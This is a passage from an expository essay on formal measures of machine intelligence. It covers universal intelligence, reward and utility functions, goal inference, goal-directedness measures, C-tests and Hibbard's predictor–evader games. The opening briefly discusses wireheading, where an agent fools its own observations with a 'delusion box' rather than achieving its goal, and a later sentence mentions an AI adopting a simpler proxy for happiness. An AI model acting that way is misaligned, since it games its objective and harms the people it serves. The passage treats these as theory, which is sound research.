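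Hibbard proposes changing this behaviour with a model-based utility function, which an agent applies to its learned model of the environment instead of its raw observations. A robot with such a function would know that painting plates on its camera lens does not put plates on the shelf. This approach requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as shooting itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

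When a measure covers many environments, it is hard to find a utility function that applies to all of them without adjustment and also refers to the world behind the observations. The number of plates on a shelf, for example, means nothing in the playground slide environment, so an assessor who used such quantities would need a separate function for each environment. A function of histories applies everywhere, but *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) compares using one to assuming that people care about their perception of their family and friends and not about the people themselves.

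### Generous and trivial utility functions

So far the assessor has chosen the utility function. If each agent is scored by its own utility function instead, agents that simply assign high values have an advantage. For example, an agent that assigns a utility of 0.9 to every history would score higher than a chess player that wins 80 percent of its games and counts only wins. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives this as the reason Legg and Hutter's measure covers only agents whose utilities are rewards from the environment.

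The same book argues for using utility functions to instruct AI systems, because they can express any complete and consistent preferences. These positions are compatible, because a utility function that works well as an instruction can still be a poor test of intelligence if the agent being tested chooses it.

Rescaling would partly prevent agents from scoring well just because their utility functions are easy to satisfy. In each environment, an assessor could subtract the worst achievable value from the agent's value and divide by the gap between the best and the worst. The agent that gives 0.9 to everything would then have no score, because the gap is zero. But an agent whose utility is 1 if its first action is "up" and 0 otherwise would still get a perfect rescaled score in every environment by always choosing "up".

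For some utility functions, very simple agents are optimal without modelling the world or doing anything else we associate with intelligence. Kosoy calls this the degeneracy problem. Kosoy notes that it seems absent from the original version with rewards, and concedes that the essay's proposal does not solve it.

The reward version also includes an environment that rewards a first move of "up", but it includes another that rewards "down", and every agent is tested in both. Using the same goals for all agents means that none gains an advantage from having an easy goal. The drawback is that an agent may score poorly on goals it never had.

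### Whether one number is enough

Both versions assume that a single number can express how well things have gone. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes the stronger claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks can be expressed by Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation, not on how it got there. The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories (the paths an agent takes through its situations). Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but the paper proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward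 or establish that none exists.

A simple case shows what can go wrong. A driver passes two junctions and should keep left at both or right at both. Suppose each junction has one reward for going left and another for going right, whatever the driver did at the other junction. Then

V(left, left) + V(right, right) = V(left, right) + V(right, left),

because each side contains the same four rewards. The two consistent policies therefore can't both beat the two inconsistent ones.

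This does not limit Legg and Hutter's measure, because their rewards can depend on the whole history. The second junction could reward the driver for repeating the first choice, as their alternation environment rewards an agent for changing its choice.

Another solution is to use more than one reward. One reward could add 1 for going left at the first junction and subtract 1 for going left at the second, while another does the reverse. Both consistent policies then total 0 on each reward, and each inconsistent policy totals −1 on one of them, so requiring a total of at least 0 on each reward selects exactly the consistent policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For sets of acceptable policies in general, it states the conditions under which suitable rewards exist but gives no algorithm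 for checking those conditions.

Michael Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when the hypothesis holds. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), they make four assumptions about what it means, and prove that a Markov reward then works if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
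- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two outcomes with the same third outcome, at the same odds, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, says in effect that putting the same step in front of two outcomes multiplies the difference between them by a discount factor γ.

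The first four axioms are enough for a utility function, but a Markov reward also requires the fifth. The driver's preferences violate the fifth because the better turn at the second junction is whichever one the driver took at the first. A discount can't account for this, since it can shrink the difference between two outcomes but can't reverse their order.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the result also depends on the assumptions that connect rewards to preferences. One assumption is roughly that preferences over policies match preferences over what those policies produce in finite time. Other assumptions might allow rewards to express different goals.

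A critic can also reject the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values have no common scale and goals with incomparable outcomes, meaning outcomes that are not equally good even though neither is better. It recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. But if some outcomes are incomparable, some agents may be too, and an intelligence measure could then no longer rank all agents.

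Alexander's *The Archimedean Trap* (2020) concerns the continuity axiom. It argues that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce general intelligence because its rewards are real numbers. Real numbers are Archimedean, so any positive amount, however small, exceeds any other amount if added to itself enough times, but some goals don't seem to have this property.

Suppose a rescue robot should save one person before any number of chairs. If every chair is worth the same positive amount, enough chairs will outweigh the person. We could make the n-th chair worth 2⁻ⁿ and the person worth 1, so that no number of chairs is worth as much as the person. This gives the right order when outcomes are certain, but the tenth chair is now worth only 1/1,024, even if the chairs are equally valuable. It can also give the wrong order when outcomes are uncertain. Ten chairs are worth about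 0.999, so the robot would save ten chairs rather than take a 99 percent chance of saving the person.

Real-valued utility functions have this problem as much as real-valued rewards do. A pair of numbers would solve it, because the robot could compare the expected number of people saved first and use chairs only to break ties. But a generally intelligent agent may not need goals with such strict priorities. People who drive to a furniture shop accept a small risk of death for a chair, and a robot that never made such trade-offs would spend all its time on tiny reductions in risk.

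### Punishments and negative intelligence

Alexander and Hutter keep real-valued rewards but let them range from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. An agent that consistently receives negative rewards then has negative intelligence, which they consider natural for a measure of average performance.

Negative rewards can make the total reward undefined. If rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. Alexander and Hutter therefore admit only computable environments in which every agent has a well-defined expected total between −1 and 1.

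An agent's dual is the agent that acts as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign. An environment's dual swaps its rewards and punishments. If an agent earns 0.6 in an environment, its dual earns −0.6 in the dual environment.

For the whole measure to have this symmetry, every environment must have the same complexity as its dual. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a reference machine to achieve this. Each program begins with one extra bit, which determines whether to run the rest as written or with rewards and punishments swapped. On such a machine,

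Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π).

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. This fixes a problem in the toy example, where "always down" beat the learner on the second machine. Every environment that rewards "down" now has an equally weighted counterpart that punishes it, so "always down" gains nothing overall. If the learner gains 0.8 in the environment that rewards "down" and loses only 0.2 in the other before it learns to avoid "down", the pair adds to its score, whatever weight the two environments share.

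Symmetry narrows the choice of reference machine but does not determine it. A symmetric machine can still give nearly all the weight to one environment and its dual, and the ranking of agents that respond to rewards then depends on that pair.

A negative score may also reflect the agent's goal rather than a lack of ability. A student who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know as much as one who answers every question right. Alexander and Hutter suggest that we could assume an agent with a negative score wants punishment, and use the absolute value of Υ. They treat the two versions as equally valid. The signed score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

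Someone who knew that an agent's score was negative could make the agent useful by reversing its rewards. But Alexander and Hutter construct a symmetric machine on which no program can determine the sign of every agent's nonzero score, and they leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this. Taking the absolute value also gives credit for only two goals, seeking reward and seeking punishment, so a machine that ignores both and makes paperclips scores 0 with or without it.

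## Measuring an agent whose goal is unknown

Universal intelligence underrates a capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. An assessor who knew that goal could count paperclips instead, but an agent's goal is often unknown. A mouse has no written goal, and a program trained with rewards may have learned to pursue something other than reward. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy suggests that it may make sense to ask whether an agent is intelligent without first fixing its utility function.

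### An average of goals is another goal

For an agent with an unknown utility function, Altair suggests in *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* that an assessor could average over utility functions and give simpler ones more weight. Suppose the weights w(u) add up to 1 and nobody tells the agent which function applies. Its average score is then

Σ w(u) × E[u(h)] = E[ū(h)], where ū(h) = Σ w(u) × u(h).

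E is the expected value over the histories h that the agent produces in a given environment or mixture of environments. The agent behaves the same way whichever utility function the assessor has in mind, so we can average over the functions first and then over the histories. The averaged function, ū, is itself a utility function, so an assessor who averages to avoid choosing a goal has still chosen one, though it may be hard to recognise.

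If every function u has the same weight as its opposite 1 − u, each pair cancels out and all policies get the same score. If the weights within a pair differ, the pair ranks policies by the function with more weight. Suppose the only candidates are "many paperclips" (u), with a weight of 0.6, and "few paperclips" (1 − u), with a weight of 0.4. Then ū = 0.6u + 0.4(1 − u) = 0.4 + 0.2u, which still ranks policies by u but shrinks the differences between their scores to a fifth. With weights of 2⁻ᴷ, any remaining ranking comes from small differences in program length between functions and their opposites, and changing the reference machine can reverse those differences.

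Any score that is the expected value of some function f of the history is likewise a utility measure, because f is a utility function even if its inventor never mentions goals. For example, f could be the number of correct predictions the agent makes.

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start, then behaves like agent A after heads and like agent B after tails. If a score is the expected value of some function of the history, this agent's score must be the average of A's and B's. A score that gives it any other value is therefore not the expected value of any such function.

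### Announcing the goal

Opposite functions don't cancel out if the assessor tells the agent which one applies, as in Goertzel's measure. But if the history includes the announcement, this is still a utility measure, with a utility function that assigns high numbers to histories in which the agent does what the assessor announced. The paperclip machine follows instructions only when that leads to more paperclips, so it may score no better than an agent that never received them. Announcing the goal therefore works for agents that accept goals, but it doesn't answer the original objection, which was about agents that already have their own.

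An assessor with access to the machine's design could replace the part that represents its goal and test the rest. In a program that searches for plans that score highly on a stored function, that part is the function. A mouse's brain may have no such part, because its goal may be spread across learned estimates of how promising each situation is.

### The goal an agent serves best

An assessor could also watch the agent and credit it with the utility function on which it does best. The paperclip machine then correctly gets a high score. Unlike an average of goals, this score isn't the expected value of a single function. For example, if paperclips and staples are the only candidate goals, a perfect paperclip maker and a perfect staple maker both score 1, but an agent that tosses a coin to decide which of them to imitate scores only 1/2.

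But every other agent can get a high score too. For any deterministic policy π, define u_π(h) to be 1 if every action in the history h is the one π would take, and 0 otherwise. Then π always gets the maximum score of 1, even if it only reads its moves from a list of recorded coin tosses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, adds that π is optimal for such a function under any prior.

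The function u_π is little more than a copy of the policy π. Describing it takes about as many bits as describing π, so attributing this goal to the agent doesn't make its behaviour easier to explain. This suggests lowering the agent's score according to the complexity of the goal.

### Charging for complicated goals

To subtract the complexity of a goal from an agent's success, we need to express success in bits. One way is to find the share of policies that do at least as well as the agent. If that share is one in eight, the agent gets 3 bits, and each halving of the share adds another bit.

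The result depends heavily on which policies the assessor compares the agent with. Suppose an agent can move "left" or "right" 20 times and always chooses "left". Let the utility function be 1 if all 20 moves are "left" and 0 otherwise, and suppose that both this function and the policy have a complexity of 6 bits. A policy that picks every move at random matches the agent with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the agent appears to have 20 bits of skill. If the comparison gives simple policies more weight, "always left" might come up with probability 2⁻⁶, and the agent then appears to have only 6 bits of skill. An irregular list of 20 coin tosses takes about 20 bits to describe, and so does the goal of following it.

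| Agent | Score against uniformly random policies | Score against mostly simple policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | 20 − 6 = 14 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Moves from 20 coin tosses | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 20 = 0 |

Under the uniform comparison, "always left" would score 994 bits over 1,000 steps, although the agent still only repeats one action. The comparison with simple policies removes this apparent skill.

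Kosoy uses this idea in PreDCA, a proposal for an AI system that would identify its user, infer the user's utility function and act on it. She measures how well a policy π serves a utility function U by

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[V_U(π′) ≥ V_U(π)].

V_U is expected utility, and π′ is a policy drawn at random from a distribution that favours simple policies. The difference g(π | U) − K(U) measures how strongly π behaves like an agent with the goal U.

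The same difference gives the odds between possible goals, because Kosoy makes the probability of a goal U proportional to 2 to the power of g(π | U) − K(U). Suppose the goal "put plates on the shelf" has a complexity of 40 bits, and a robot's policy has a g of 90 bits for that goal. For the goal "make exactly these arm movements", g and the complexity might both be 300 bits. The differences are 50 and 0, so the plate goal is 2⁵⁰ times as probable.

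*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops a closely related measure. For a given utility function and prior, it takes the length of the shortest program for a policy that does at least as well as π, and subtracts the combined complexity of the utility function and prior. The score is the largest such difference over all utility functions and priors. A policy does as well as itself, so a computable policy can't score more than its own complexity plus a constant. AIXI, which is uncomputable, has an infinite score. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Hardly any do if the policy is a long list of coin tosses, and she conjectures that randomly generated policies usually have low scores.

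Changing the reference machine changes this score by at most a constant. Under universal intelligence, a dogmatic prior could give a policy of doing nothing a score close to the maximum. That can't happen with this score, because the maximum is infinite and doing nothing has a short program. The constant may still be large for an unusual reference machine, so a difference of a few bits between two agents means little.

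A commenter on the overview raises the more serious problem that very good policies can have short programs. Suppose a program that searches through all possible plans takes 500 bits, and the goal takes another 100. Given enough running time, this 600-bit policy could outperform any human at the goal. No human could then score above 600 − 100 = 500 bits for that goal, however hard it was.

Kosoy agrees that this is important, and calls the version with unlimited computing a toy model. A more realistic version would use a complexity measure she defined earlier, which adds weighted terms for memory and the logarithm of computing time to the length of the program. If each doubling of time adds one bit, a search through 2³⁰⁰ plans adds 300 bits, about as much as storing the right plan in the program. Slow searches would then no longer easily match a fast agent. But the assessor has to choose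 a weight for each resource, and those weights affect the scores.

### Optimisation power

Kosoy notes that for a fixed utility function and prior, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's *optimisation power* with policies in place of outcomes. Yudkowsky ranks possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The agent's optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, so an outcome in the best 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits.

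This measure requires a preference order but no utility scale. Doubling the utility of the best outcome doesn't change the score, because that outcome was already ranked first. An agent that assigns a utility of 0.9 to everything gets 0 bits, because all outcomes are at least as good as the one that occurred. This removes the advantage that utility functions with high values had in the earlier comparison.

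The number of bits depends on how the assessor counts outcomes, though, even when the room and the preferences are the same. If a robot puts all ten plates on the shelf, it has achieved one of 1,024 possible arrangements, which is worth 10 bits. If the assessor looks only at how many plates are on the shelf, the robot has achieved one of 11 outcomes, which is worth about 3.5 bits.

The agent may also not have caused the outcome. If the plates were already on the shelf, a robot that never moved would still get 10 bits. The assessor has to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. Kosoy's version does this by comparing policies in the same environment, and in the plates example doing nothing is a simple policy that also succeeds. Comparing expected utilities also avoids giving a lottery winner about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million win.

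Averaging over many attempts would reduce the effect of luck on optimisation power, but the average is the expected value of a function of the outcome, which makes it a utility measure with a definite attitude to risk. Suppose one robot always shelves seven plates, while another shelves all ten half the time and none otherwise. If we count arrangements, 176 of the 1,024 have at least seven plates on the shelf, so the steady robot gets about 2.5 bits each time, while the erratic one averages 5 bits. But the steady robot shelves more plates on average, seven compared with five. Both measures rank more plates above fewer, so that preference order alone can't determine which robot did better.

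Yudkowsky describes intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources an agent uses. This ratio has the same flaw as Goertzel's quotient, because a weak agent that uses almost no resources can score very high. Measuring optimisation power also requires knowing the agent's preferences. An assessor who chooses the preference ordering after seeing the outcome can rank that outcome first, so complex orderings need to be penalised, just as complex utility functions do.

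### Agent or device

Some things are easier to describe without attributing a goal to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes a physical stance, which predicts a system from its construction and the laws of physics, from an intentional stance, which treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* turns this distinction into a calculation. It describes a device directly, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a utility function that the agent tries to maximise.

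Three of Dennett's examples show the difference. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but that wouldn't explain the shape of its path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a Go program, can play well without searching ahead. It is simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

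The calculation averages the predictions of all the devices under consideration, giving a probability M_d for the observed behaviour. It does the same for agents with different goals, giving M_g. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Each agent can make mistakes, choosing a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over all error rates ε from 0 to 1.

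The paper tries this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the agents' possible goals. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell it is facing. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic devices.

Suppose the triangle is already heading right and makes ten moves along a row, ending on the red balloon. Each move is the only best one for an agent that wants the red balloon. Such an agent makes ten best moves in a row with probability 1/11, averaged over all error rates. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so M_g is at least 1/44. The formula for devices gives 1/880. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 20/21, or about 95 percent.

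The result is different if the triangle makes two laps around the edge of a five-by-five room with the balloons away from the walls. Half of its moves bring it closer to any given balloon and half take it further away, so no fixed goal predicts its route well. Treating the triangle as a device that goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns predicts the route much better. The same formulas favour a device by more than 2,000 to 1.

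Whether the triangle looks like an agent also depends on which goals the observer considers. If there were 100 equally likely goals instead of four, the red goal would contribute only 1/1,100 to M_g in the straight-line case, less than the 1/880 for devices. The triangle would then look like an agent only if other goals helped to predict the path. The paper also uses a prior in which the agent switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so an agent can change its goal occasionally and still count as an agent.

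If the calculation includes all computable devices and allows unlimited computing time, a version of the short-program problem returns. Some device contains an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds only the length of the interpreter to the description. The evidence that something is an agent therefore never exceeds a fixed number of bits. To fix this, the paper uses a prior that penalises devices for slow computation. But the calculation doesn't penalise agents for the computation their planning requires, so almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's utility function. The verdict can thus depend heavily on how the penalties for computation and description length are weighted against each other.

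A system can also have a high probability of being an agent without being very intelligent. The triangle only has to move in a straight line, which is much easier than winning at Go. The method could help an assessor identify an agent's goal, but measuring how well the agent pursues it would still require comparing its policy with others or testing it on a range of harder tasks.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

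*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of the degree to which a system pursues a goal, partly because many concerns about harm from AI involve systems that pursue goals. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), adapts a method for inferring rewards from behaviour.

For each level of expected utility that some policy could achieve under a utility function U, MEG finds the most random policy that achieves it. Each of these policies is a prediction of what a system with the goal U would do at that level of competence. The system's score is the number of bits by which the best of these predictions beats a uniformly random guess.

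Suppose an animal repeatedly sees whether some cheese is on the left or the right, and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. Predicting each move by giving both sides equal probability has a log loss of 1 bit. Predicting that the animal goes to the cheese with a probability of 80 percent lowers the average loss to about 0.72 bits, so the animal scores about 0.28 bits per move, the improvement from assuming the goal. An animal that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit per move, and one that moves at random scores 0.

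An animal that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the levels include the lowest achievable utility. This resembles taking the absolute value of universal intelligence in Alexander and Hutter's version with punishments. The equal score makes sense for a measure of how well a goal explains behaviour, because an observer who knows where the cheese is can predict every move in both cases.

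The assessor doesn't have to know the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues also define MEG for a class of possible utility functions and for a set of variables that the system's goals may involve. If cheese is equally often on the left and the right, an animal that always goes left scores 0 when the only variable is whether it finds the cheese, but 1 bit per move when the variables include its position, since "be on the left" then counts as a goal. Restricting the variables can therefore exclude a utility function that merely describes the policy. The assessor still has to decide which variables are reasonable, which requires some idea of what goals the system might have.

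MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for computing MEG in causal models and in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. They prove that MEG meets several conditions they consider desirable and demonstrate the algorithms in small experiments. As a measure of intelligence, however, MEG has a limitation similar to that of *Agents and Devices*. A faultless thermostat gets the full 1 bit for each choice between on and off. A chess player with 30 legal moves can get up to about 4.9 bits per move, but only because there are more moves, and a trivial game with 30 options would allow just as many bits.

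### What behaviour can't settle

A player who always guesses "zero" in the Two Coins Game with fair coins may want to lose and be good at it, want to win and be bad at it, or not care. Each explanation combines a goal with a planner (a rule that turns goals into behaviour), and all three predict the same guesses.

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that attributing a utility function to an agent is essentially impossible from behaviour alone. Their result holds even if we prefer the simplest explanation. Any goal and planner that together produce a policy π contain enough information to reconstruct π, so describing the pair takes at least K(π) bits, minus a constant. An empty goal paired with a planner that always follows π takes at most K(π) bits, plus another constant, so no sensible explanation can be much shorter than this useless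 one.

Reversing the goal adds just as little to the length of the description. A few extra bits turn a planner that maximises a utility function into one that minimises the negative of that function. The two pairs of planner and utility function produce identical behaviour but give the agent opposite utility functions, so a preference for short descriptions can't reliably tell them apart.

Kosoy takes the opposite view about behaviour because the two accounts require different things of an explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that is very bad at achieving its goal. Kosoy looks for a simple goal that the policy π serves better than other simple policies do, which assumes that agents are good at getting what they want. A utility function that merely rewards following π then fails as an explanation, because its complexity cancels whatever π gains by following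 it. This avoids the impossibility argument, but anyone who thinks that people often act against their own goals has a reason to reject the assumption.

Even a perfect agent's behavior does not fully determine its goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, the functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A commenter asked about slightly changing the utility of situations far from anything the agent would do. For example, if a strange Go position had a utility of −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated, because setting the utility to 0 after an action the agent never takes does not change its behavior. She listed possible repairs, and a weaker version may be true.

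The utility function may be even less well defined for a policy with a low score. Kosoy writes that there is no canonical way to attribute a utility function to a rock, and she expects stable answers only for highly agentic policies.

However, an assessor may not need to identify an agent's goal to measure its intelligence. Suppose a woman works to make other people happy. A utility function that counts a chemical marker of happiness in their brains might be simpler than one that captures what she means by happiness, and her actions might serve both about equally well. An AI system that adopted the simpler function could do things she would hate. But her intelligence score would hardly change if the assessor used one function instead of the other, because the score depends on how well she serves the best-fitting goal, not on which goal that is. Assessors who distrust any inferred goal can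 instead measure how well an agent acquires things that help with almost any goal, such as energy.

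## Measures based on prediction

Prediction is an attractive basis for a measure of intelligence that doesn't specify a goal. Predicting what happens next is useful for almost any goal, and an assessor can check whether an agent's predictions are correct without knowing what the agent wants.

### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

The C-test dates from the late 1990s and looks like a page from an IQ test. The subject sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to continue it. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives three examples.

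| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The easiest series moves forward three letters at a time. The series at difficulty 12 interleaves a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, with a, c, e, g, which skips every other letter. One rule that fits the hardest series divides it into the blocks c-a-b, d-b-c-c and e-c-d-d-d. From one block to the next, each letter advances one place in the alphabet and the last letter appears one more time.

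The difficulties come from a formula and not from trials with people. The test uses Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, Kt, which also counts running time. Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, give the definition:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)] over all programs p that print x.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints a series in 1,024 steps, and a 26-bit program prints it in 8 steps. The totals are 20 + 10 = 30 and 26 + 3 = 29, so if no other program has a lower total, the series has a Kt of 29.

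Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once the tester has found a program with a total of 29, only programs shorter than 29 bits can have a lower total, and the tester can stop running each one after a known number of steps. To compute K, the tester would have to wait for programs that may never halt.

For each difficulty h from 1 to H, the tester draws N series at random, all equally likely. The subject's score is

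I(π) = Σ hᵉ × (share of the N series at difficulty h that π continues correctly).

The exponent e sets how much more the harder series count. Suppose there are three levels, and Ann gets shares of 1, 0.6 and 0 while Ben gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. With e = 0, all levels count equally and Ann scores higher, 1.6 to 1.5. With e = 1, Ben scores higher, 2.7 to 2.2.

In preliminary experiments, people's results correlated with the calculated difficulty of the series and with their IQ scores. The link with difficulty is more impressive, because the difficulty was calculated without asking people which series they found hard. The link with IQ is weak evidence about machines, because a program built only for such series could do well on both tests. Prediction tests are still used, however. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) test frontier AI models on compression and prediction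 because they want a metric that doesn't depend on human-centred questions.

Using complexity as a measure of difficulty also makes the choice of reference machine matter less. A change of machine that adds 5 bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight in universal intelligence by 32, but the same increase moves a series only 5 places up the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo says, however, that this stability holds for complexities that are not very small. The three sample series lie only 5 places apart, so a modest change in their complexities from switching machines could reorder them.

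### When the solution differs from the task

Hernández-Orallo disputes the common view that universal intelligence is the C-test extended from series to interactive environments. In a letter series, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so both have the same complexity. In an interactive environment the two complexities can differ, because a very complex environment may have a very simple good policy.

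He therefore defines the difficulty of an environment μ as the length L of the shortest policy that does well enough in it:

difficulty(μ) = min{L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε}.

R is the agent's result, between 0 and 1, and ε is a tolerance. Any task that an 80-bit policy passes has a difficulty of at most 80, and in general every policy's results drop to zero above some difficulty. The tester can therefore give all levels of difficulty equal weight and still get a finite total.

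This addresses one of Hibbard's objections, that hard environments get very little weight. But a level can contain infinitely many tasks, so Hernández-Orallo still has to weight the tasks within each level unequally, and he uses 2⁻ᴷ. The extension also reintroduces the result R, so every task has a goal again.

### Opponents that try not to be predicted

*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) calls prediction the essence of intelligence and proposes to measure it with a game. In each round, a predictor and an evader both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the choices match, and otherwise the evader wins. Each remembers all the other's earlier choices. The predictor "learns to predict" the evader if it wins every round from some point onwards.

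Hibbard ranks predictors by the opponents, called evaders, that they can learn to predict. The simpler version of his measure limits evaders' memory by making them finite-state machines. Eₘ is the set of all evaders with at most m states. A predictor's intelligence is the greatest m for which it learns to predict every evader in Eₘ, or 0 if it fails at m = 1.

The play of an evader with one state depends only on the predictor's last guess, so there are only four such evaders. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the last guess and one plays its opposite. In round 1 they treat the last guess as 0. Hibbard constructs a predictor that keeps a list of the evaders it might be facing. It guesses whatever the first evader on the list would play, and after each round it removes every evader that would have played differently from the actual opponent.

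| Evader | Evader's first five choices | Predictor's guesses | Last wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Round 1 |
| Copies the last guess | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| Reverses the last guess | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | Round 3 |

This predictor learns all four, so it reaches level 1. It doesn't reach level 2, because a two-state evader can play 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. That rules out every evader on the predictor's list by round 2, after which the predictor guesses 0 in every round and is wrong half the time. Hibbard's detailed score (m, t) adds the time t by which the predictor has stopped making mistakes against every evader at its level m. Here the score is (1, 3). A higher m is better, and for equal m a lower t is better.

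The same method works at any level if the list of candidate evaders is long enough, but the list soon becomes enormous. With a fixed starting state, there are (2m)²ᵐ tables for evaders with m states, which gives 256 for two states and about 10²⁶ for ten. The construction proves that each level has a predictor that reaches it, but it is not a practical way to build one.

The other version limits the evader's computing time instead of its memory. Hibbard takes a list of time limits f₁, f₂, f₃, …, each at least as high as the one before. They come from the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. A predictor's intelligence is the greatest m for which it learns every evader whose computing time eventually stays below fₘ. For any computable, increasing time limit, some predictor learns every evader that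 runs within the limit, and some evader escapes every predictor that runs within it. Therefore, no predictor with a primitive recursive running time can reach every level.

This arrangement addresses two of Hibbard's complaints about universal intelligence. Beating harder opponents raises the score, whereas under universal intelligence it adds almost nothing. Early mistakes don't lower m, so agents have time to learn. Computing power also matters, because an evader with enough of it can defeat the predictor.

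The drawback is an all-or-nothing standard. A predictor that could beat every evader with up to ten states except "always 1" would score 0, the same as one that never learned anything. Hibbard suggests letting agents pass by correctly predicting some proportion of rounds between one half and all. This relaxes the standard within a game, but failing a single game can still determine the score.

### How fast the opponents' running time grows

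The time-limited measure rates a predictor as more intelligent if it learns evaders whose running time grows faster. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, separate this idea from Hibbard's particular list of time limits, which they call somewhat arbitrary. The difference between levels 7 and 8 on that list is a poor measure of how much harder the evaders are to learn.

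The function tₑ(n) is the longest time that evader e takes to respond to any history of n guesses. This definition also corrects a small error in the original. Any method for comparing how fast such functions grow can then be used to compare predictors. One such method is Big-O notation, in which a function is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some constant multiple of n². A predictor has intelligence O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is O(n²). The resulting classes are nested, since any predictor that qualifies for O(n³) also qualifies for O(n²), but predictors don't receive a numerical score.

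Alexander and Hibbard prove that no real-valued scale without an upper limit can always give faster-growing functions higher scores. For example, suppose a scale gave n a score of 1, n² a score of 2, n³ a score of 3 and so on. The function 2ⁿ eventually outgrows each of these, so its score would have to exceed every whole number, and no real number does.

Ordinal numbers don't have this problem, because they continue past the whole numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and beyond. One standard system, the slow-growing hierarchy, matches each ordinal up to a certain limit with a function:

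| Ordinal | Function of n |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| ω | n |
| ω + 1 | n + 1 |
| ω × 2 | 2n |
| ω² | n² |

A predictor that learns every evader whose running time eventually stays below n² scores at least ω². If it learns every evader whose running time eventually stays below the function for the highest ordinal in the system, it scores infinity. A fast-growing hierarchy can distinguish stronger predictors before their scores reach infinity, but it distinguishes weaker ones less finely. Alexander and Hibbard also describe versions that use hyperreal and surreal numbers. These distinguish growth rates more finely but depend on a free ultrafilter, as does Alexander's election among environments.

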